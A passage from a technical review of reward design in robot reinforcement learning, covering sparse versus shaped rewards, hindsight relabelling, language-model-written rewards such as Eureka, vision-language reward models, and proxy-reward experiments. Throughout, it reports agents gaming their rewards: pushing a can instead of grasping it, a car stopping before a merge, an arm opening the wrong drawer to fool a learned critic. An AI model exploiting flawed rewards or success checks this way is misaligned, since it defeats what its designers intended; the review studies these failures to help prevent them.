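The agents also exploited the extra term. Simulated pendulums earned the intrinsic reward by spinning freely, and the hopper earned it by thrashing about. Shah and colleagues stopped this by adding damping to the joints, which limits their speed. They acknowledge that the damping changes the environment and leaves the flaw in the reward.

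The hand-designed reward for the hopper also had a drawback, because it drops to zero whenever the torso is outside a set range of heights. All ten test runs with the new reward hopped upright, but some crouched so deeply between hops that they left this range and scored nothing. These hoppers travelled about 40% faster on average than those trained on the hand-designed reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that the range is too narrow for fast hopping, in which case a term meant to ensure good posture also ruled out a better gait.

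### Why sparse rewards often fail to start

Despite these problems, designers keep using dense rewards, because an agent that never succeeds can learn nothing from a reward for success. Vasan and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether an agent could learn a minimum-time task. Before training, they let the agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In simulation, agents that reached the goal more often at this stage later learned better.

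The count depends on the time limit, after which the robot starts again from somewhere else. A long limit gives the robot more time to find the goal by chance, but it can also leave the robot stuck for a long time where nothing useful happens. Vasan and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a setting to adjust. Adjusting it doesn't change the task in the minimum-time version, because the step count continues after each restart until the robot reaches the goal.

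The target is at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps, or one in every 2,000. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that minimum rate about one batch in eight would contain a success. Its memory of 100,000 steps would hold about 50.

They then trained four real robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward.

| Robot | The episode ends when | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 random steps |
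|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | a bean bag fills over 12% of the image | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 |
| UR5 arm | a red target fills over 1.5% of the image | 6 s | 14.4 |
| Create, a wheeled robot | a green note fills at least 20% of the image | 15 s | 18.8 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | a charger symbol is centred and fills about 25% of the image | 30 s | 11 |

All four learned their tasks, the slowest after about four and a half hours of robot experience. This is good evidence that a reward of −1 per step can work on hardware without any guiding terms. It is weaker evidence for the prediction rule, because Vasan and colleagues chose a time limit for each robot that put it above the threshold, so the experiments didn't test how reliably the rule identifies tasks that will fail.

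The way an agent randomises its actions also affects whether it finds the goal. Many agents draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on the policy's most likely action. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, point out that nearly all such actions lie close to the centre, so the agent rarely tries anything very different from what it already does. They instead use a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A Gaussian action lies more than four scale units from the centre about once in 16,000 draws, and a Cauchy action does so about once in six. They report better results on several tasks with sparse rewards, including a hopper that earned a point only after moving two units forward. But changing the distribution alone made training unstable, so they also had to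 change how the algorithm updates the policy.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) instead lets an agent learn from failed attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) compares this to a hockey player who misses the net on the right and learns how to hit a net that stands further to the right. The policy takes the goal as one of its inputs. After each attempt, the algorithm stores the attempt both with its original goal and with a goal that it did achieve, such as the spot where the puck stopped. The relabelled copy counts as a success, so the agent can learn from almost every attempt.

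"Hindsight Experience Replay" demonstrates the effect of its method, HER, with a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a row of bits matches a target pattern. The agent loses a point for each step before the match. A standard algorithm could handle at most 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With HER, the same algorithm easily handled 50 bits, which have more than a million billion.

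Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at its target. They found that HER performed better with this sparse reward than with shaped ones, and suggest that shaped rewards often compromise on what the designer cares about, which is success. In *RoboBallet* (2025), which uses HER to train several robot arms to work together, HER with a sparse reward did about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward. The tuning could explain why the difference was smaller, since a poor shaped reward is easy to beat. Both papers compare how well the agents performed, so we can't learn much from either about whether sparse and shaped rewards led to different solutions.

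Agents trained with HER still need luck or help. Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't at first train the arm to pick up the box, so they started half the training episodes with the box already in its gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this help, and the arm trained with HER always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could also learn if some targets were on the table and the rest were in the air.

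This kind of help can influence the solution even if the reward stays sparse. An arm that starts half its attempts holding the box gets much more practice at carrying it than at moving it in other ways. In the pushing task, by contrast, the researchers locked the gripper's fingers and gave no example of how to move the box, and the arm learned a mixture of pushing and rolling.

Riedmiller and colleagues try to help the agent explore without changing the main task's reward. Their agent learns several simple skills alongside the main task, such as touching or moving an object, each with its own reward and policy. A scheduler switches between these policies during an episode. For example, after the policy for moving objects has run, the arm is often next to an object, which makes lifting easier to discover. The policy for the main task still trains only on the main reward. Like potential-based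 shaping, this method leaves the best policy for the main task unchanged but affects what the agent tries while learning.

### Success rates before and after training

Human demonstrations are another way to get an agent started. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The model first learned to imitate human demonstrations of each task. It then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. It chose its movements from a set of 256 action codes, so its control was fine-grained but not strictly continuous.

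The model made eight attempts from each starting situation. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight and made the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. If all eight failed, every reward equalled the average and there was nothing to learn, so the program discarded those attempts.

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in five tasks for a two-armed robot and measured the average success rate before and after reinforcement learning.

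| Demonstrations per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The model had already been trained on a large amount of other robot data, but without demonstrations of these tasks it never succeeded, so it never improved. It also improved little when its initial success rate was very low. In a task that required picking up two bottles, its success rate rose from 1.2% to 4.3% with 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7% to 68.3% with 1,000. If each attempt succeeds independently, about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success when the success rate is 1.2%, compared with about 94% when it is 29.7%. The actual shares would have been somewhat different, because the model acted more randomly during training than in the tests.

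Li and colleagues describe this as a threshold, below which reinforcement learning brings little. Some initial success is necessary with this reward, but how far the model then improves also depends on the task. With 100 demonstrations, the model's success rate rose from 9.4% to 51.6% on moving a can next to a pot, but only from 10.1% to 18.8% on placing a phone on a stand. On a set of long tasks from another benchmark, LIBERO, the success rate of a model that had seen one demonstration of each task rose from 17.3% to 91.7%.

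### The can that the robot stopped grasping

In every demonstration of the can task, the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down beside the pot. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can along the table instead. It also learned to push in a similar task that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues named this behaviour "pushcut", meaning a shortcut by pushing.

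Li and colleagues attribute pushcut, in which the model pushes the object instead of grasping it, to the sparse reward. A successful push receives the same reward as a successful grasp, so the model could use whichever worked. Training by imitation alone would have kept it close to the demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations, its success rate on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2% during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the new behaviour helped. But Li and colleagues illustrate pushcut with image sequences and don't report how many of the successful attempts were pushes.

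They also did not train a version with a dense reward, so the link to sparsity is their interpretation. A dense reward for bringing the can closer to the pot might have made no difference, since pushing would have earned it too. Only a term that favoured grasping or lifting would have discouraged pushing. As with the scooting robots, what the reward measures may matter more than how often it changes.

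Other changes to the training could have contributed. Li and colleagues made the model's choice of actions more random and allowed unlikely actions to become common more quickly. They also removed a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, partly because it might limit exploration. With that penalty in place, the same sparse reward might have produced fewer pushes.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the training with a bonus for grasping, and again with a reward for reducing the distance to the pot, and counting the pushes in each case. No replication from 2026 seems to have included this test. When Li and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, they kept the abstract's claim that the model finds new patterns.

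It is also uncertain whether the pushes would work outside the simulator. Li and colleagues tested their method on real robot arms, where it raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%, but none of the four tasks was one where pushcut had appeared. Pushing depends on friction between the can and the table, which physics engines approximate, so the results for other tasks don't show whether it would work on a real robot.

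### What the success check leaves out

With a sparse reward, the designer expresses the intended behavior mainly through the check for success. If the check covers only where the can ends up, pushing the can there earns the same reward as carrying it. Pushing is probably fine for a sealed can on a smooth table, but it would be a bad solution for an open can of paint, or for a real robot that had to move the can across a gap between two tables.

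The same is true of the other sparse rewards in these experiments. The green note in front of the wheeled robot represents a destination, but the episode ends when enough of the image is green, so another green object might also end it. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked only whether the object was close enough to its target. Such a check might not rule out moving the table, as an arm did in FetchPush.

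None of these experiments measured how often agents exploit a success check, and Li and colleagues don't report that their agents did so. The evidence that agents do this comes from individual cases like the one in FetchPush.

A designer who wants the can carried could require it to leave the table. Pushing would then not be enough, but the model still might not grasp the can. Popov and colleagues' arm met a very similar requirement by turning the brick upside down.

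## Studies of how people and language models write rewards

Case reports usually start from the finished reward. They seldom explain how someone came to write, for example, a reward that led an arm to flip a brick, or to count a can beside a pot as a success however it got there. A few researchers have instead checked published rewards for mistakes or watched people write new ones. Since 2023, language models have also written many robot rewards, so researchers can compare them with human authors.

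### Rewards that rank a crash above a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers in which reinforcement learning agents learned to drive. They studied ten in detail. This mostly meant writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. They then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

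| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 rewards clearly contained shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong order of preference | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | all 9 tolerated far more crashes than people do |
| Loopholes that agents learn | no catastrophic ones; one car hugged the centre of the track because the reward paid for it |
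| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | no count |
| Outcomes counted twice | no count |
| Design by trial and error | all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

Much of the shaping was based on how a careful driver usually behaves. For example, one reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

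The check on risk asks how often a car may crash before parking scores higher than driving. It compares a parked car, a trip that succeeds and a trip that crashes halfway. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking score the same when

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision, and the destination is 10 kilometres away. Parking earns 0, a successful trip earns 100, and a crash halfway earns 50 − 100 = −50. Driving and parking have the same expected score if one trip in three succeeds and the other two end in crashes. The car then crashes twice in 20 kilometres, or once every 10 kilometres. A car that crashes slightly less often than this scores higher on average by driving than by staying parked. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would need a penalty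 of 10 million points. With a penalty below 50, even a certain crash halfway scores higher than parking, and seven of the nine rewards contained this mistake.

By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The calculation leaves out discounting, which most of the papers used. Discounting makes a crash late in a trip count for less, so including it would hardly make these rewards stricter.

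One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to a realistic value as the driving improves. The teams had instead adjusted their rewards until they were satisfied with the agent's driving. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no catastrophic loopholes because of this adjustment, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. Watching the car is much less likely to reveal that the penalty for a rare crash is wrong.

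*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. It warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed people making mistakes as they designed rewards. In their task, Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses the goal exactly.

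Before involving other people, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did at the real task. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate reshuffled the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). One reward led to a score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. When the researchers repeated the comparison across four algorithms with 107 rewards that people had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward can therefore be overfitted, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings its author used and badly with others.

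They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the exact reward, but 97% of participants added guiding terms. 53% submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task, because its best policy failed for at least some positions of the food and water.

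One participant's reward was −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that waits by the water therefore collects about 0.5 per step while staying hungry. If the food is three steps away, the agent has a 73% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and the best policy is to go to the food. At nine steps the chance is 39%, and the best policy is to stay by the water. The same participant had warned during the session against rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty.

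Most participants (83%) chose a reward for each state based on how good that state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time, although the agent maximises their total. A designer makes the same mistake when an arm can earn more by hovering near its target than by finishing the task. The example also supports the premise of inverse reward design, that a written reward is reliable evidence of what its author wants only in situations like those the author had in mind.

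Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and whose final one worked on at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test, because a final reward counted as overfit even if it did worse with only one algorithm, and Booth and colleagues didn't rerun the algorithm settings each participant had chosen.

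The percentages also come from a grid world with six actions and no torques or contact forces to exploit. The researchers could calculate the best policy for each reward, which nobody can do for a walking robot. Experts who get four numbers wrong will probably also make mistakes with a dozen terms in a humanoid's reward. But they would usually have more than an hour to write it, so 53% isn't an estimate of how many robot rewards are wrong.

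### Eureka

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model, write the rewards. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the existing reward, and wrote 16 dense rewards as short programs. Eureka trained a policy on each and kept the reward whose policy did best on the task's own measure of success. It then showed GPT-4 how each term of that reward had changed during training and asked for 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds.

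The Eureka paper covers 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot and reports that Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the more detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure probably counts ties as wins.

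The human rewards were a strong baseline, because the researchers who designed the tasks had written them and the learning algorithm's settings suited those rewards. But Eureka had the advantage of choosing among its rewards with the same measure that later decided the comparison, while the researchers may also have cared about things the measure ignored.

On the nine tasks in the first group, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively but produced much better policies than the human rewards did. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

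Rewards with a low correlation can still have the same goal. A potential-based bonus changes the reward at almost every step without changing the best policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares rewards after removing such bonuses, on a scale where 0 means the same best policies and about 0.7 means no relation. Rewards from Eureka and three later methods were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward on Meta-World's manipulation tasks, and 0.3 to 0.45 on four simple MuJoCo tasks. The tasks and the language model differ from those in the original study, but some of the strangeness of Eureka's rewards may well have come from bonuses that guide learning rather than from a different goal.

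Ma and colleagues also found that Eureka's highest-scoring reward didn't produce the behaviour people liked best. They had a person describe in words what was wrong with a running humanoid, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting gait was slower but more stable, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the gait from the highest-scoring reward.

### Thrown packages and a painful scratch

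Later systems let a model watch the robot. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) set a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. Eureka's feedback consisted of numbers, in which a throw and a gentle push can look the same.

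Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, rates each one from video and revises the reward. In one round, the humanoid delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso. RDA noticed that the hands were barely touching the box and multiplied the reward for forward motion by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact),

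which is zero unless both hands touch the box. The humanoid had been delivering the package successfully since early in the search, when its behaviour matched the instruction with a rating of only 0.30 out of 1. A search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve. With feedback from video, the rating rose to 0.68.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's average rating was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's human-written rewards. Its success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's. The model that gave the ratings and the one that revised the rewards were both OpenAI vision-language models, so they may have missed some of the same things.

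People rated such policies less favorably. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of policies trained on rewards that the language model Claude Opus 5 had written using several of these methods. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Another policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

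Across all tasks, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completing the task, and 11 of those (15%) got very low marks for naturalness. This is about as close as these studies come to a rate of exploitation, but it is rough because the researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores and an unnatural gait isn't always an exploit.

### The wrong drawer

A vision-language model can also supply the reward directly, by scoring the robot's attempts from camera images. This avoids writing code for each task, but the agent then trains on the model's errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy for assembling a nut that learned to collect false signs of success. Its predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5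 for placing a toy monkey on a towel while the robot was still holding the monkey in the air, and 2 out of 5 for a drawer that the robot had opened. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports contradictory rewards for the same motion after the instruction was paraphrased.

*VLAW* (2026) found that its model said "yes" too readily when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. A simple safeguard, counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, sharply reduced false positives in a check of 40 attempts.

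In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built safeguards into the training of the reward model. They trained it on more than a million recordings, including many failures. They paired videos with the wrong instructions and gave these pairs a target progress score of zero. They also played parts of successful videos backwards to show the model progress being undone. Robots that learned with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternative.

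In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that these precautions had missed. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
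| The simulator's own check | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, little better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, and these were easy to recognise. A designer who looked only at the success rate or the overall accuracy would conclude that Robometer had worked.

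The same easy failures explain why both outcomes grew. For training that penalises moving away from the original policy, the ideal result is

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score/β),

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. An outcome doesn't have to score higher than success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the average of what it replaces.

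Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that designers can run before training. Its predictions held in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. The team also found a repair in which the simulator, after each attempt, puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and renders the images again, so opening the upper drawer earns nothing. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer in simulation, but only to 10.8% with the repair. The repair needs a simulator during training, so it can't be used for a robot that learns entirely in the real world.

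Robometer's training included wrong instructions, but probably too few that named another object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

### What each kind of author leaves out

People in these studies often chose the right things to reward but got the quantities wrong, such as the penalty for a crash or the total reward for 200 steps beside the water. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, Eureka started from a human-written reward, and the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's usual one on every task they tried. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

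A language model that can test hundreds of rewards can get the quantities right more easily. Its rewards more often leave out how the task should be done, such as gently or with both hands, when the success measure doesn't cover it. People leave this out too. They wrote the humanoid benchmark's walking and crawling rewards, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents two simple hand-written policies that scored well on them by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. None of these studies compared the number of exploits when people and language models had the same instructions and number of attempts, so it isn't clear which produces more.

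Whether revision removes an exploit depends on the feedback. Revising rewards based on a score removes exploits that lower the score and keeps those that raise it. In the same benchmark study, five rounds of revision generally improved the policies but didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. On the Meta-World tasks, the distance between the revised rewards and the benchmark's shrank significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and grew in ten.

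Revising a reward from video can remove exploits that a viewer would recognise, such as throwing a package. It can leave or even reward exploits that look right on camera, such as the hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Human ratings of task completion agreed well with the benchmark's scores on Meta-World (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly on the tasks with patients (0.36), where success depends partly on forces that viewers cannot see. The vision-language model's ratings were also least accurate for the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. The study's researchers recommend giving such judges measurements as well as images, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. A force reading would have exposed the scratching policy, but someone would have had to think of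 including it.

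## Experiments varying the agent's capability and the precision of its actions

Popov and colleagues' arm was skilful enough to collect the grasping reward by turning the brick upside down. A less skilful arm might never have revealed this flaw in the reward. Researchers can test how much the agent's skill matters by keeping the reward fixed and changing the agent.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced experiments that vary the agent's capability and the precision of its actions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, and a true reward for each environment, so they could measure both proxy and true returns as the agents improved.

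Two of the four environments involve continuous control. In one, the agent sets the acceleration of self-driving cars that share a road with cars programmed to drive like people. In the other, it sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The remaining two are a simulated pandemic, in which the agent chooses lockdown rules, and the Atari game Riverraid.

The proxies contain three kinds of mistake. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives one too much or too little weight. An ontological mistake uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, for example average speed instead of commuting time. A scope mistake measures only part of what matters, such as the traffic near a junction instead of on the whole road. The table shows how the true reward changed as the policy networks grew.

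| Environment | Kind of mistake | What the proxy did | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | penalised acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Misweighting | penalised lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | used speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Scope | measured speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
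| Pandemic | Misweighting | gave health too little weight | no | no |
| Pandemic | Ontological | left out political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | gave smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Ontological | added a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Ontological | used health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at some level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

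The researchers wrote all nine proxies to be faulty, so the five failures don't indicate how often handwritten rewards fail. The four harmless cases are informative for the same reason. Almost any two different rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, yet larger networks did no damage with these four proxies. Three of the four were misweightings, where the proxy still included everything the designer cared about. But a proxy that was harmless for every network in the experiment could still fail with a more capable one.

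In the insulin task, the proxy reward measured the risk to the patient's health and the true reward measured the cost of treatment, so a more capable agent kept the patient safer at greater expense. Whether that counts as a failure depends heavily on the choice of true reward, since a health insurer might consider it one but many patients wouldn't.

### The car that never merges

The clearest phase transition happened in a task where the agent controlled a car on a slip road joining a highway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, including its own, while the true reward depended on the average commuting time. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped their car before the merge so that the highway traffic never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the agent's car never arrived.

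Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one car is on the slip road, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. Stopping therefore raises the average speed from 20 to about 23.8 metres per second (20 × 25 / 21), even counting the stopped car as zero. The average commute is also shorter at first, but it reaches 50 seconds again once the stopped car has waited 250 seconds, and about 67 seconds after ten minutes. The average commute keeps growing for as long as the car waits, but the average speed doesn't fall any further because the car already counts as zero.

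A gradual gain in skill can cause a sudden change in behaviour. For example, merging might earn 20 points on the proxy for a network of any size, while stopping earns more as the agent gets better at it, because a car that stops in the wrong place also holds up the highway. If larger networks raise the value of stopping smoothly from 17 points to 23, the agent switches from merging to stopping when that value passes 20, and the true reward drops suddenly. This is only a possible mechanism, since Pan and colleagues didn't measure these values. It would explain why tests on smaller networks can give no warning of the drop, a problem that led Pan and colleagues to propose a detection task, Polynomaly.

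Newer experiments have found similar jumps in robot control with rewards that were not faulty. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach whatever goal they were given, using networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. Most earlier work used two to five layers. Performance often stayed low until the network reached a critical depth, then jumped. For a four-legged robot in one maze, this depth was 8 layers.

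Adding layers to the network also changed the agent's behaviour. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In a harder task, the humanoid had to get past a wall to reach its goal. With 64 layers it struggled to get around the wall and collapsed, but with 256 it learned to vault over it, or to sit on top and worm its way across. Wang and colleagues measured success by the time spent near the goal, so vaulting was a good solution. It would be a bad one only if the wall was there to keep the robot out. Greater capability thus replaced one odd behaviour, the dive at the goal, with ordinary walking, but made another possible in the harder task.

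### Rounding the actions

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely an agent could act. They rounded each action to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a larger ε meant coarser control. With ε = 0.5, an acceleration of 0.7 is rounded to 0.5, and one of 0.2 is rounded to 0. Agents with finer actions earned about the same proxy reward as those with coarser ones but less true reward, so a designer couldn't have detected the difference from the training score alone.

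Coarse actions could protect the true reward in two ways. The agent may be unable to carry out the exploit accurately enough, or it may be less likely to discover the exploit because rounding erases exploratory changes too small to move the action to a different multiple of ε. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A high score does not always depend on fine control. Agents that can choose any torque often use only the two extremes. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and a household thermostat that switches the heating fully on or off is an example.

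### Full torque in one direction or the other

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested how much performance agents lose when they can only apply full torque in one direction or the other. They replaced the Gaussian distribution from which actions are usually sampled with a weighted coin toss for each joint. An arm with seven joints then has 2⁷ = 128 possible actions, compared with the 2,187 that Lillicrap and colleagues counted for three settings per joint.

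Agents restricted to the extremes of their action range generally did about as well as unrestricted agents. The comparison covered four learning algorithms and simulated tasks such as running, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. The unrestricted agents also came to favour extreme actions, most clearly when controlling a finger that spins an object, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. On the cart, the unrestricted agents used full force to swing the pole up and very little to keep it balanced.

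Agents restricted from using intermediate torques might have done well only because large actions help them explore. To test this, Seyde and colleagues also trained restricted agents to copy fully trained unrestricted ones. The restricted copies performed about as well as unrestricted copies on every task except the humanoid, so the original policies had rarely depended on intermediate torques.

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of the best way to steer a system, had predicted this since the 1950s. At any moment, a torque a between −1 and 1 affects the total reward in two ways. It may have an immediate cost c(a), and it pushes the body towards states that are worth more or less later. For many machines, the push is proportional to the torque, as it is in the simulator's equation of motion while nothing touches anything. The best action is then the one that maximises

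k·a − c(a),

where k measures how much future reward a push in the positive direction would bring at that moment. If actions cost nothing, only k·a is left. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so the best torque is +1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. Intermediate torques can be optimal only when k is exactly zero. The table gives the best torque for other costs.

| Cost of a torque | k = 0.6 | k = 1.6 | k = 3 |
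|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal to its size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal to its square | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

A penalty equal to the size of the torque adds a third option, switching the motor off. Only a squared penalty makes moderate torques worthwhile. The usual Reacher reward includes a squared penalty, so in theory it should produce gentler movements than the minimum-time reward, which has no penalty on torque. The derivation assumes that time is continuous and nothing is random. Seyde and colleagues argue that the time steps in these tasks are short enough for the derivation to be a good guide.

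Heavy bodies also smooth out abrupt commands. A motor that pushes at full force, forward in 60% of the steps and backward in the other 40%, gives an average forward push of 20% of full force, so an agent can replace precise forces with precise timing. A car could do the same with rounded accelerations. This makes it less obvious why rounding mattered in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps its more important effect was on which solutions the agent discovered.

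Bang-bang control is acceptable in the simulated tasks because the reward doesn't penalize it, but on a real robot it wastes energy and wears out the joints. A similar omission from the reward let the tokamak controller strain its coils. Robustness tests wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because simulated gearboxes don't wear out. When Seyde and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction, delayed their sensors, added noise and dropped some of the signals, the policies restricted to bang-bang control performed about as well as the unrestricted ones.

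Designers usually respond with an action penalty. Seyde and colleagues tried penalising large torques, abrupt changes in torque, and both at once. The movements became smaller and smoother, as intended, but the gaits were only slightly more robust, and the four-legged robot did worse on the original reward.

The penalties caused a different failure when the task reward was sparse. Unrestricted agents learned to avoid the penalty by hardly moving, so they got a return of zero and never discovered the reward for succeeding. The restricted agents solved the tasks. Their only actions, +1 and −1, have the same square, so every action incurred the same penalty and the penalty didn't discourage them from moving. However, they kept incurring the full penalty after they had succeeded, even when a smaller action would have been enough.

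### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

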